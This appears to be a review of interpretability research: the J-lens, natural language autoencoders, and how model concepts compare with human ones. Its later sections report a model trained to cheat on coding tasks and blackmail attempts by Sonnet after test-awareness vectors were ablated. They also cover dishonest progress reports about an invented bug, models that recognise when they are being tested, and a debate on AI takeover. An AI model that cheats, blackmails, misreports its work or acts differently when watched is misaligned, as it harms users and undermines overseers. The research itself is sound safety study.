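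Some features act mainly on attention. Liu and Deng used model weights to find features that should change where the next layer attends. Removing these features changed the predicted attention more than removing comparable features did, by a median ratio of at least 43 for features that affect what a position attends to and at least 9 for features that affect how much attention a position receives. Attention-related activity peaked in the middle layers, where researchers usually search for abstract concepts.

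Labels describe what activates a feature, so the figure of about a quarter does not measure how many features have correct labels. A real sarcasm feature might well fail Liu and Deng's spelling test, because "sure", "brilliant" and "obviously" are spelled so differently. It might also affect the output only by directing the model's attention to the remark that makes the praise insincere.

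## Evidence from reading internal states into words

Liu and Deng multiplied a feature's direction by the model's output matrix to find which tokens the feature promotes. This method ignores whatever the later layers do with the feature. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which takes those layers into account. It lists the words that an activation makes a model more likely to say, either immediately or later in the text. A second method from Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder, turns an activation into a few short passages of English. Both make internal states easy to read, but a readout alone does not prove that the model uses the concepts in it.

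### How the J-lens works

A small change to the residual stream at one layer passes through all the later layers and alters the stream at the end of the model, both at the same position and at later ones. The Jacobian is the matrix that gives the size of these effects. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\;\text{prompts},\; i \le j}\; \frac{\partial\, y_j}{\partial\, x_i}$$

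Here $x_i$ is the activation at layer $\ell$ and position $i$, and $y_j$ is the activation at the end of the model, at position $j$, which is either the same position or a later one. This gives one matrix for each layer. To read an activation $h_\ell$ from layer $\ell$, the lens replaces all the later layers with that matrix and then applies the model's usual output step:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

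where $W_U$ is the output matrix and "norm" is the final rescaling. Every token in the vocabulary gets a score, and the highest-scoring tokens form the readout.

Averaging over contexts separates a direction's general tendency to make the model say a word from its effects in a particular context. Suppose that in each of ten contexts, a small push along a "France" direction raises the score of "France" by 0.5 and the score of one other word by 2. The other word is different each time, such as "Paris" in a sentence about capitals or "French" in one about languages. The other word gains more in any single context, but averaged over all ten, "France" gains 0.5 and each of the other words only 0.2, so the lens reads the direction as "France".

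Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix gives an older method, the logit lens, which works well in late layers but mostly returns fragments in earlier ones. The tuned lens fits a map that predicts the model's final output from each activation, so it tends to skip intermediate steps and return the answer. On a question whose answer was the colour of Mars, the tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, while the J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red".

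Each token also has its own direction at each layer, called its J-lens vector, which is the token's row of $W_U J_\ell$. Researchers can exchange two of these vectors in an activation:

$$h' = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

where the columns of $V$ are the two vectors, $c$ holds their strengths in $h$, and $\sigma$ swaps those strengths. If "spider" has a strength of 3 and "ant" 0.2, then afterwards "spider" has 0.2 and "ant" 3, and the rest of the activation is unchanged.

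The J-lens finds directions by their effect on the output, so some connection between its readouts and the model's replies is built in. Experiments on words the model does not say are therefore more informative.

### Concepts held in mind during another task

Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall". Partway through "crookedly", the top word in the readout was "orange" across a range of layers. When they told it to work out 3² − 2 while copying the same sentence, the readout contained "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven". In the last few layers, the readout switched to the rest of the word "crookedly". Without any such instruction, the target concepts almost never appeared.

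Much of the citrus effect may be priming. A concept appeared in the readout almost as often when the prompt only mentioned it as when the prompt told the model to focus on it. Telling the model not to think about the concept made little difference, but describing it as irrelevant reduced its presence. The evidence for deliberate control is therefore mixed, but the experiment shows that a readout can contain concepts that play no role in the text the model is writing. Priming cannot explain "nine", because the model had to calculate it.

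### Intermediate steps of silent reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal, which neither the prompt nor the answer names. The lens found "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the model's answer from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions of this kind, the exchange made the predicted new answer the most likely one in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. To test whether the "ant" vector worked only because it contained some of the direction for "6", the researchers also swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which each swap took effect. Swapping the intermediate concept worked earlier, by about 17% of the model's depth, as expected if the model identifies the animal first and then recalls how many legs it has.

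The researchers also built directions for the intermediate concepts without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied each concept in different ways. They split each direction into a part that 25 J-lens vectors could express and a remainder. The first part typically accounted for only 10–15% of the direction's variance, but swapping it changed the answer as predicted on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28% of the questions, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-lens strengths at their normal values.

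As in the Dallas experiment, the facts determine the new answer in advance. The results therefore support the fourth level of claim, use by the model's own computation, for the questions where the exchange worked, and extend that evidence from one prompt to dozens.

If several computations can use the same representation of a concept, changing that representation should affect all of them. In prompts about France's capital, language and continent, replacing the direction for "France" in the model's activations with the one for "China" produced the right answer for China each time. Across 16 such questions about countries, months, animals and numbers, replacements like this succeeded in only 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. They worked best for countries and poorly for number words, which were only weakly present in the activations before the replacement. The model may represent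 small numbers in some other way, or may calculate with them without using these directions.

### When a concept is present but unused

The clearest evidence separating a concept's presence from its use comes from passages whose language is obvious but never named. While Sonnet 4.5 read a question about a Spanish passage, Gurnee and colleagues replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the model's internal state. The model then identified the passage's language as French. It gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language, and the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the currency before the euro. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected when someone had inserted a French sentence.

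Across eight passages, the exchange changed the model's answers to questions about the language on almost every trial but left the continuations mostly unchanged. The name of the language appeared in the readout about equally often in all the tasks. A monitor based only on the readout would therefore have detected "Spanish" in every task, including those where the model did not need it. The model must also represent Spanish in another form that controls which language it writes in.

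Line lengths gave a similar result, but the concept was sometimes absent from the readout. When Sonnet continued a text with lines of roughly equal length, it broke the lines in the right places, but no numbers appeared in the readout. When asked for the length of a line, it answered 46, and numbers appeared in the readout at twenty positions. Replacing numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not change where the model broke its lines.

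The researchers then ablated the ten most active J-lens vectors at each position across a band of layers, except any whose word was among the model's ten most likely next tokens. With the widest band, accuracy on the two-step questions fell almost to zero, while most predictions on ordinary text changed much less. The model could still classify the sentiment of a text, judge whether a sentence was grammatical and find an answer in a passage. It became worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 at analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets. Its performance on mathematics problems fell less when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then store intermediate results in the text.

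The text remained fluent, but its content often became generic. The researchers interpret this as a loss of flexible reasoning that leaves "automatic" processing intact. This interpretation is less certain than the result, because the ablation barely changed performance on multiple-choice exam questions but lowered it on open trivia questions, although both test factual recall. The ablation spared only words that were likely to come next, so it may also have removed words that the model was preparing to write a little later, which would particularly harm free answers. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will need the J-lens vectors. They suggest that a task could be defined as automatic for a model if it doesn't need these vectors, but this would make it true by definition that automatic tasks don't need them.

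### How much of the activity is involved

Gurnee and colleagues use the term "J-space" for activations that a few J-lens vectors can combine to form. The J-space part accounts for at most 10% of the variance in Sonnet 4.5's activations. This part has recognisable content only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model. Earlier readouts are mostly noise, and later ones mostly predict the next token. Only a small fraction of sparse autoencoder features have directions close to the J-space, and the rest are mostly features for syntax and bookkeeping.

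The researchers counted how many vectors are active at once by rebuilding activations from more and more of them until the next vector helped no more than a random direction would. The median was about 25, but these are not necessarily 25 separate ideas. When the model read a list of unrelated words, the readout at any comma contained only about six of them across all layers, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of 80 animals, nearly all of them appeared in the readout once the model had read the first few, including animals it had not yet reached. Together, these words seem to represent one idea, "animals".

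A small share of the variance can still have a large effect on the model's answers. In a test of what the model reports when asked to think of something, the researchers split directions for whole concepts into a J-space part and a remainder, as they had for the intermediate steps. The J-space part held only 6–7% of the variance, but swapping it put the new concept among the model's top five answers on 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder. Sparse autoencoders aim to reconstruct as much of the variance as possible, so in principle a dictionary could explain 90% of it and still lose everything that the J-lens finds.

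### Nanda's assessment and replication

Anthropic invited outside experts to respond, and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One reply is by Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who divides the work into four claims:

- Models have a "cognitive space" that stores some intermediate results. Nanda is convinced, and considers this by far the most interesting claim.
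- The logit lens and the J-lens both give access to this space, and the J-lens does so better. Nanda accepts this too.
- The J-lens is useful in practice, for instance in auditing a model's behaviour. Nanda is somewhat persuaded.
- The space is analogous to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists propose for the human brain. Nanda takes no strong position.

Nanda, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia also tested the method on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model, using only 25 prompts to compute the average. Nanda reports that the core claims replicated, though the individual results were mixed. Swapping concepts had a weak effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. Tests on several languages and on misspelled words worked, but the tests on rhymes and arithmetic failed, possibly because of experimental mistakes or because Qwen is a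 weaker model.

The result for two-step questions matters most for deciding whether a model uses intermediate concepts. In Qwen, swapping the intermediate concept had an effect, but swapping the answer always had a larger one. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, which may share a general direction for Frenchness. If so, swapping "France" would change the answer even if the model never took a separate step through France. The timing test makes this explanation unlikely for Sonnet, but it remains open for Qwen. The replication therefore supports the lens as a way of reading activations more strongly than it supports the account of silent reasoning. Another replication attempt, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, failed on a much smaller and older model. *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides lenses for eight models,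 so researchers can now check more widely.

Nanda expects the J-lens to miss some important concepts and to produce many false positives. Some concepts have no matching token, and averaging over ordinary text gives only a rough direction for the rest. The errors are likely to matter more in interventions than in readouts, because ablating that direction removes only part of the concept, and steering harder to compensate also amplifies the error. Nanda would use the lens to suggest explanations for a model's behaviour, which other methods would have to test.

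The Qwen experiments also found something close to irony detection. Chinese tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared in the readouts of puns, crossword clues and other ambiguous sentences. Steering against these tokens made Qwen less likely to recognise the pun in "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", but ablating them had little effect. The researchers had selected prompts on which the tokens were clearly present, and used the strongest steering that left the text coherent. The tokens may help Qwen resolve ambiguity, or may only accompany its uncertainty.

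### Concepts longer than one token

Each J-lens vector belongs to one token, but many concepts have names that span several tokens. When Sonnet read emails that would allow it to blackmail someone, the lens returned only "black", so a reader would have to guess that it was part of "blackmail".

Gurnee and colleagues tried two solutions. For the "template lens", Claude wrote passages for each of about 12,700 common words, each ending just before that word would naturally appear. If $\mu_w$ is the average activation at the end of the passages for the word $w$, its direction is

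$$t_w = (\Sigma + \lambda I)^{-1}(\mu_w - \mu)$$

where $\mu$ is the average for all words, $\Sigma$ describes how the activations vary, and $\lambda$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The inverse matrix reduces the weight of directions in which activations vary a lot anyway. On two-step questions whose intermediate concept had one to four tokens, the J-lens became much worse as the concept grew longer, while the template lens did not. Exchanging "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven" changed the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* from Russian to German, which was impossible with the J-lens vectors for the first tokens of the two names. But the template lens sometimes skips to the answer, as the tuned lens does, and researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance.

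The "oracle lens" is not limited to a fixed vocabulary. One trained model proposes short phrases, a second turns each phrase into a direction, and a weighted sum of those directions has to match the activation. On the blackmail emails, it produced "blackmail him by revealing". It needs much more compute than the J-lens. On average, it accounted for 31% of the variance in Haiku 4.5's activations, after rescaling to equalise the variance in different directions.

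*Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) ranks candidate phrases by deriving a direction from the text of each and comparing that direction with the activation. As a check, the researchers keep the candidates fixed, substitute a different activation and see whether the ranking changes.

Even a complete vocabulary would not show how concepts relate to each other, such as who bit whom, and the word "blackmail" alone would not reveal the model's attitude to it. The oracle lens produces phrases, which help with this, and whole sentences could in principle help more.

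### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder compresses an activation into English, whereas a sparse autoencoder compresses it into a list of feature strengths. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built one from two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one the activation came from, produces an estimate of the original activation from that description.

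Without preparation, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. The researchers therefore first trained both parts on activations paired with summaries, written by Claude Opus 4.5, of the text that had produced them. They then trained the two parts together to reduce the error

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\|h - \hat h(z)\|^2$$

where $z$ is the description of activation $h$, and $\hat h(z)$ is the reconstruction. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement learning: it writes several descriptions of each activation, and those that lead to better reconstructions earn a higher reward. A penalty keeps its writing close to the style it had at the start, because the error alone gives it no reason to write anything a person could understand.

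The standard measure of success compares this error with the error from always guessing the average activation. If the average guess has an error of 0.5 and the autoencoder has an error of 0.15, the autoencoder explains 70% of the variance. After the initial training on summaries, it usually explained 30–40%. Further training raised this to 60–80% in three Claude models.

To check whether high reconstruction depended on a private code between the two parts, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the descriptions, shuffled their order or translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information must lie in what the words mean. The descriptions also became better at revealing facts that the researchers already knew, such as a user's occupation, though some gains were small. On one classification test for Opus 4.6, accuracy rose from 83% to 86%.

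Editing a description can also change the model's behaviour. At the end of the line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the description of Opus 4.6's activation mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version, and steered the model with the difference. About half the time, the poem then ended as expected from the edit. In another test, the system prompt rewarded even numbers, but the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made Opus more likely to give an odd number. The second edit is better evidence than the first because it did not contain the word the model was supposed to produce.

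The method has also led to discoveries that other evidence confirmed. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the reply began, which led the researchers to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the answers.

### How a fluent description can be wrong

The descriptions often contain false details. One description of a text about Korean history mentioned a specific chronicle that was not in the text. General statements about a text's theme were more reliable than names or quotations, and statements that recurred at several positions were more often true. Further training did not reduce the rate of false statements.

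*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out a more basic problem. Good reconstruction shows that a description identifies an activation, but not that the description is true. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "the user is angry" whenever a message was in capital letters. The reconstructor could learn to turn that phrase into the activation for capital letters, and reconstruction would be excellent. Changing the phrase to "the user is furious" would make little difference to the reconstruction, so the test for a private code would not reveal the mistake.

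In practice, the verbalizer starts from summaries of real text, which makes such an arbitrary error less likely. Deleting true statements from a description also harmed reconstruction more than deleting false ones, although Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the difference too noisy to use for judging individual statements. But all these checks concern statements about the text, and nobody can check directly whether a model believes that someone is testing it.

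The researchers tried to check indirectly whether the model believed it was being tested. Descriptions of its internal states mentioned a test more often during evaluations than during ordinary use, and usually less often when the researchers made an evaluation more realistic. They also mentioned a test more often when the researchers steered the model towards awareness of being tested. Šekrst and Geld reply that an activation representing artificial prompts or the format of a benchmark would respond in the same ways. The results show that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use, but a belief about being tested is only one interpretation of that difference.

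The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it can also infer things that the activation does not contain. The oracle lens reduces this risk by fixing the second model in advance, so that it cannot adapt to content the first model makes up. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) proposes a different training method to make descriptions more accurate. A concept's absence from a description is only weak evidence that the model does not represent it. For example, in a model trained to exploit biases in how its replies were scored, descriptions from an autoencoder near the middle layer mentioned this aim, while those from one at a later layer mentioned only particular biases.

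### Deception, conflict and honesty

The J-lens experiments provide good evidence that Claude uses its internal representations of concepts such as "spider" and "Spanish". They largely answer, at least for Claude, the common complaint that interpretability research finds features without showing that models use them. The evidence is weaker for the abstract ideas that matter most for safety, and it differs from case to case.

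Some of the evidence consists only of readouts. Gurnee and colleagues examined a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. When someone asked it for an ordinary program to check credit-card numbers, the readout at the start of its reply contained "fake", "secretly" and "fraud", which were almost absent from a comparison model's readout. The result suggests that the lens can reveal a hidden disposition, but the researchers did not remove the words to see whether the cheating stopped. Nanda was not particularly impressed, suspecting that this kind of training leaves a signal that is easy to detect.

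In the experiment closest to inner conflict, researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between options such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then began its reply with the option it had rejected. The word "BUT", in capitals, appeared strongly in the readout. It was much weaker when the reply began with the preferred option, a factual error or a choice that did not suit some other person, which is good evidence that the signal is selective. Yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option it had been given, so the apparent objection had no obvious effect on its answer.

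An ablation experiment provides causal evidence on whether a model recognises a test. In a blackmail scenario, words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the readout before Sonnet replied. After a set of these vectors was removed, the share of runs in which the model wrote that it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and blackmail attempts rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Nanda points out that the ablation might simply stop the model from writing such words, and that what a model has written affects what it does next. The result therefore supports the claim that these vectors influence behaviour, but it does not establish that a silent belief about being tested had restrained the model.

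The evidence for honesty is stronger. Gurnee and colleagues trained Haiku 4.5 to write about ethical principles when someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. They then tested it without interruptions, in situations where an agent had invented a software bug and had to report on its progress. On a scale from 0 to 1, its average dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more common in the readouts. Ablating 176 vectors for such words raised the score to 0.22. The same ablation left the original model at 0.25, so the increase was specific to the trained model. On a second test, which involved instructions to deceive a user, training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and ablation raised it to only 0.23. Ablation therefore reversed most of the improvement on the first test and part of it on the second. The researchers removed all the vectors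 together, so the experiment does not show which of the concepts the model needed. It also does not show whether any of them works as a person's concept of honesty does.

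## Comparing model concepts with human concepts

The vectors that Gurnee and colleagues ablated in the honesty experiment had readable names, such as "ethical" and "honestly". Being readable is one way a concept inside a model can be humanlike. The concept might also group things as people do, extend to unfamiliar cases as people would, or play the same part in thought as the human concept.

A clear label is evidence that people can interpret a feature, but not that the feature matches a human concept or affects the model's behaviour. For example, a labelling model might call a feature "deception" because it is active on false statements, even though the feature groups honest mistakes with lies and people distinguish the two. Another feature might separate lies from mistakes in ordinary text but fail to activate on a technically true answer worded to mislead. A feature that got all these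 cases right might still have no effect on whether the model's answers rely on what the speaker says.

### How researchers measure similarity

Most comparisons concern grouping, because researchers can test it the same way in people and models. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. The third object can affect how similar the other two seem. In an example from *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019), people might pair "tomato" with "milk" if the third object is "table", since both are food, but not if it is "wine", since milk and wine have more in common.

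A language model can answer the question in words, or researchers can calculate a choice from its activations. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* describes the calculation for image-recognition networks. It takes the dot product of the activations for each pair,

$$S_{ij} = z_i \cdot z_j$$

and keeps the pair with the highest value, which leaves the remaining object as the odd one out. Suppose the activations have three entries, for food, drink and furniture. Let tomato be (3, 0, 0), milk (2, 2, 0), wine (1, 3, 0) and table (0, 0, 3). With tomato, milk and table, the only pair above zero is tomato and milk, at 6, so table is the odd one out. With wine in place of table, milk and wine score 8, so tomato is.

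Representational similarity analysis compares the whole pattern of similarities. Researchers list the similarity of every pair for people, make the same list for the model, and correlate the two:

| Pair | People's rating (1–7) | Model's dot product |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato and milk | 3 | 6 |
| Tomato and wine | 2 | 3 |
| Milk and wine | 5 | 8 |

The pairs are in the same order in both columns, so the rank correlation is 1. If the model had ranked tomato and wine above tomato and milk, the correlation would fall to 0.5, although tomato would still be the odd one out. The method never matches one system's coordinates to another's, so it can compare a brain with a transformer even though they have no coordinates in common.

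A third measure, typicality, is how good an example something is of its category. For instance, people consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin. Researchers ask people to rate such examples and check whether a model ranks them similarly.

People also disagree, which limits how well any model can predict their choices. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates that even perfect knowledge of the typical answer would predict an individual's odd-one-out choice only about 67.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing. The representations from Llama 3 70B scored below the 67.7% limit.

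### Everyday objects

Du, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, collected odd-one-out choices on about 4.7 million sets of three objects, drawn from a pool of 1,854. They tested GPT-3.5, which received descriptions of the objects, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which received images. Both models are now old. They then looked for a small set of dimensions that could reproduce each system's choices, and settled on 66, the number that earlier work had found for people.

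Many of the models' dimensions, such as "animal-related" and "food-related", were easy to name and had counterparts in people. Dimensions for white, red, tubular and spherical appeared only in people, while separate dimensions for vegetables, frozen treats and headwear appeared only in the models. A simple classifier sorted 83.4% of objects into the right one of 18 categories using GPT-3.5's dimensions, 78.3% using Gemini's and 87.1% using people's, compared with about 10% by chance.

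These figures show that the models' choices follow sensible categories, but they don't measure how closely those choices match people's. Du and colleagues compared two open models with people on the similarities among 48 objects. Similarities derived from the models' choices correlated with people's at 0.70 for Qwen2-VL, which processes images, and 0.51 for Llama 3.1. When the researchers derived the similarities from the models' activations instead, the correlations were 0.42 for Qwen2-VL and 0.49 for Llama 3.1.

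The drop for Qwen2-VL matters because features come from activations. It may occur because comparing whole activations gives weight to everything they contain, including information irrelevant to how similar two objects are. When the model answers a question about similarity, its later layers can select what is relevant. Humanlike answers are therefore weak evidence that the directions inside a model are arranged in a humanlike way, and there is little reason to expect strange answers from a model just because its arrangement is unfamiliar.

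More recent models match people's judgements of how similar words are fairly well. In *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment*, Ogg, Bose and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate the similarity of every pair among 67 words, and compared the results with the average ratings of eight people. The rank correlation was 0.776 for GPT-5-mini and 0.765 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GloVe, a set of word vectors that predates large language models, reached 0.643, so statistics about which words occur together can account for much of the agreement.

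GPT-5-mini's ratings correlated more strongly with people's for pairs within a category, such as "cow" and "goat" (0.859), than for pairs from different categories, such as "cow" and "phone" (0.626). The models that did best overall tended to rate cross-category pairs near zero, whereas people saw gradations among them. No model reproduced the differences between individual people.

Human concepts also stay fairly stable when the task changes. People's ratings of words correlated at 0.729 with similarities derived from other people's judgements of images. GPT-5-mini's ratings of words correlated less well with its own ratings of images, at 0.478 for one set of images and 0.625 for another. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) found the same inconsistency in an earlier model. Similarities based on the model's lists of features explained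 89% of the variance in people's pairwise ratings, while those based on its odd-one-out choices explained 69%. Results from any two ways of questioning the model agreed less closely than the corresponding results from people. A single high correlation may therefore depend on the choice of task.

Developers can also train models directly to agree with people. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* describes a vision model that predicts people's odd-one-out choices 61.7% of the time, close to the estimated ceiling of 66.67%. The researchers used it to train other vision models, all of which then matched people's choices better. After such training, a high score on the same task is weak evidence that a model's concepts are humanlike in other ways, so a fair test would use a different task.

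### Typicality and compression

In *From Tokens to Thoughts*, Shani, Soffer and colleagues (2025) compared more than 40 models with classic psychological data on 1,049 items in 34 categories. For each model, they grouped the activations for the items using k-means clustering and compared the clusters with the human categories. This required access to the models' internals, so they could not include closed models such as GPT-5 and Claude. On their main measure, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical groupings, models typically scored about 0.55 at the best layer. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times larger.

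The models matched human judgments much less closely within categories. The researchers measured an item's typicality by its cosine similarity to its category, such as "robin" to "bird". The correlation with people's typicality ratings was below 0.2 for most models, though BERT reached 0.38. The layers that separated categories best matched those ratings less closely than the models' input embeddings did.

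However, the cosine between two words' vectors is a crude measure, because a model could represent how typical a bird is along one direction that contributes little to the cosine. When Ogg and colleagues asked for similarity ratings, current models matched people best within categories. The two studies don't contradict each other, because they tested different models and different judgements. The typicality result is evidence about how activations are arranged, and doesn't show that a model would call a penguin a typical bird.

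Shani and colleagues also asked whether models and people make the same compromise between compression and detail. Grouping all birds together saves information but loses the difference between a robin and a penguin. They score a grouping $C$ of a set of items $X$ by

$$\mathcal{L} = I(X;C) + \beta\,\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{c}\sum_{i \in c}\|e_i - \bar e_c\|^2$$

where $e_i$ is the vector for item $i$, $\bar e_c$ is the average vector of its group, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is. For eight items in two groups of four, this is 1 bit, and for four groups of two it is 2 bits. The second term measures how spread out the groups are. Fewer groups lower the first term and usually raise the second.

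With $\beta = 1$, the models' clusters scored lower than the human categories at every number of groups tested, meaning they were a more efficient compromise. Shani and colleagues conclude that models favour statistical compression, while people keep "inefficient" categories that support flexible reasoning.

The result supports a weaker claim than that, because part of the models' advantage comes from the method. K-means chooses clusters to reduce the spread in the second term, whereas people formed categories such as furniture for other purposes. The score also had no correlation with the models' results on MMLU, a standard exam. The comparison does show that human categories are not the tightest available clusters, which is a reason not to expect an algorithm that optimises for compactness to recover them.

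### Abstract ideas

People can't point to justice or availability the way they can point to a robin. According to one theory, they understand such abstract concepts by connecting them to experience. "Art", for example, might bring to mind a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or a favourite concert. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested whether models make similar connections.

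Researchers asked 21 models for four properties or associations of each of 293 abstract nouns, following an earlier experiment with people. Another model sorted the answers into four categories: sensory or motor experience, internal states and emotion, social content, and verbal association. For each category, the researchers correlated each tested model's share of such answers with people's share across all the nouns. For example, a model scores well on emotion if it gives emotional answers for the same nouns as people do.

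No model's average correlation with people exceeded 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. GPT-5.4 scored 0.30 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.26. Models gave more verbal associations than people did and fewer answers about emotions and internal states. In a second experiment, with 235 abstract words and different categories, the best model scored about 0.37, compared with 0.92 for people. In both experiments, the models resembled one another more than they did people, and larger models were not reliably closer to people.

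The models did much better when the researchers named the dimension. When models rated how strongly 751 nouns relate to emotion, colour, morality and eleven other dimensions, the best model's ratings had an average correlation of 0.76 with people's, against a human ceiling of about 0.87. Larger models did better. On the 93 words that appeared in both experiments, models reached 78.4% of the human ceiling when rating words but only 31.8% when listing properties. The models evidently have much of the relevant information but use it differently when they answer freely.

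Training as an assistant might explain some of this difference, since the style a model learns also affects the associations it gives when asked. Models without that training were moderately closer to people, but their answers had the same overall pattern. Changing the wording of the request or the number of properties did not remove the difference. Using a model to sort the properties also introduces error, but the average correlation changed by only 0.014 when two of the researchers sorted three models' answers by hand.

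Chlapanis and colleagues then looked for features in two Gemma 3 models. For most dimensions, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings, sometimes higher than that of the model's own ratings. These correlations are higher than they would be on new words, because each feature was picked as the best of many candidates. Steering with a "social" feature increased social answers by 14.7%, and steering with a sensory one increased sensory answers by 5.3%. The features were also active on some words outside their categories.

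A feature can have a readable label, track human ratings and influence a model's output even if the model uses abstract concepts quite differently from people. The researchers treat the steering only as a check on the labels, because amplifying a feature overrides what the model would normally do.

### Honesty and schmonesty

The difference between a readable concept and a human one is central to a dispute about AI risk. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will produce AI systems with strange, inhuman drives. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Carlsmith (2025) summarises and criticises their argument. Carlsmith wrote the essay shortly before joining Anthropic.

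As Carlsmith reconstructs the argument, training rewards behaviour, so it produces whatever mix of drives happened to lead to rewarded behaviour. On this argument, the outcome that best satisfied those drives would be nearly worthless to people, and a superintelligent system could take over the world to achieve it. Carlsmith doubts that the drives must be so alien, and doubts even more that disaster follows if they are.

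Carlsmith calls motives "human-like" if they are structured by human concepts. A machine whose only goal was paperclips, as people understand paperclips, would have human-like motives in this sense. Finding a human concept inside a model therefore does not show that the model has any good motives.

Carlsmith's case against alien minds begins with training on human text, which gives models concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early enough to shape their motives. Yudkowsky and Soares favour a comparison with evolution, but early humans had no concept of genetic fitness that evolution could have turned into a motive. Carlsmith also counts the human-legible representations that interpretability researchers find as some evidence, but concedes "serious selection effects", since researchers mostly look for and publish features they can name. Any good predictor is likely to learn a concept that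 marks a real division in the world, though this argument seems stronger for dogs or Texas than for honesty, whose boundaries depend partly on human customs.

Yudkowsky and Soares reply, with good reason, that a model can understand a concept without caring about it. A model needs a concept of honesty to predict what honest people write, whether or not it is honest itself. They also expect good behaviour in training to predict later behaviour poorly. Human tastes led our ancestors to nourishing food, but the same tastes draw us to ice cream now that technology has made it possible. A superintelligent system would constantly face options unlike those in its training, and these would expose differences that had never mattered before.

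Carlsmith answers with two imaginary AI systems. One refuses certain actions because they would be dishonest. The other has a slightly different concept, "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. The second system is still safe if the two concepts agree in the dangerous situations it actually encounters. Similarly, two people may disagree about what counts as honest in bizarre hypothetical cases, yet both be trustworthy in an unusual real one.

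The answer relies on a distinction between classifying and maximising. Image classifiers make mistakes that people would not, but they still recognise most unfamiliar photographs of cats. A search for the most cat-like image would be much more likely to exploit any flaw in the classifier's concept of a cat. Carlsmith thinks that safety mostly requires AI systems to recognise and reject forbidden actions, which resembles classifying. Carlsmith adds that nobody has shown that small errors in the concepts behind such refusals would usually lead to disaster.

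Ordinary testing could easily miss the difference between the two concepts. If honesty and schmonesty disagree on a fraction $d$ of cases, the chance that $n$ random tests show no disagreement is

$$(1-d)^n$$

If the concepts disagree in one case in 1,000, the chance that 500 tests all miss the disagreement is about 61%. If a system then considered 10,000 possible actions of the same kind, the concepts would disagree on about ten. If schmonesty permitted a useful lie in one of those ten, a system searching for the most effective plan might well choose it.

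The best objection to the comparison with image classifiers is that classifiers do not search through options. An audience member raised this at Carlsmith's talk on the essay in December 2025, and Carlsmith agreed that intense search is a reason to worry about how concepts generalise. He also accepts in the essay that a system pursuing a long-term goal may look for ways around its constraints. But he points out that this problem would remain even if the system's concept of honesty matched the human one perfectly, because the system might find a way to take over without lying.

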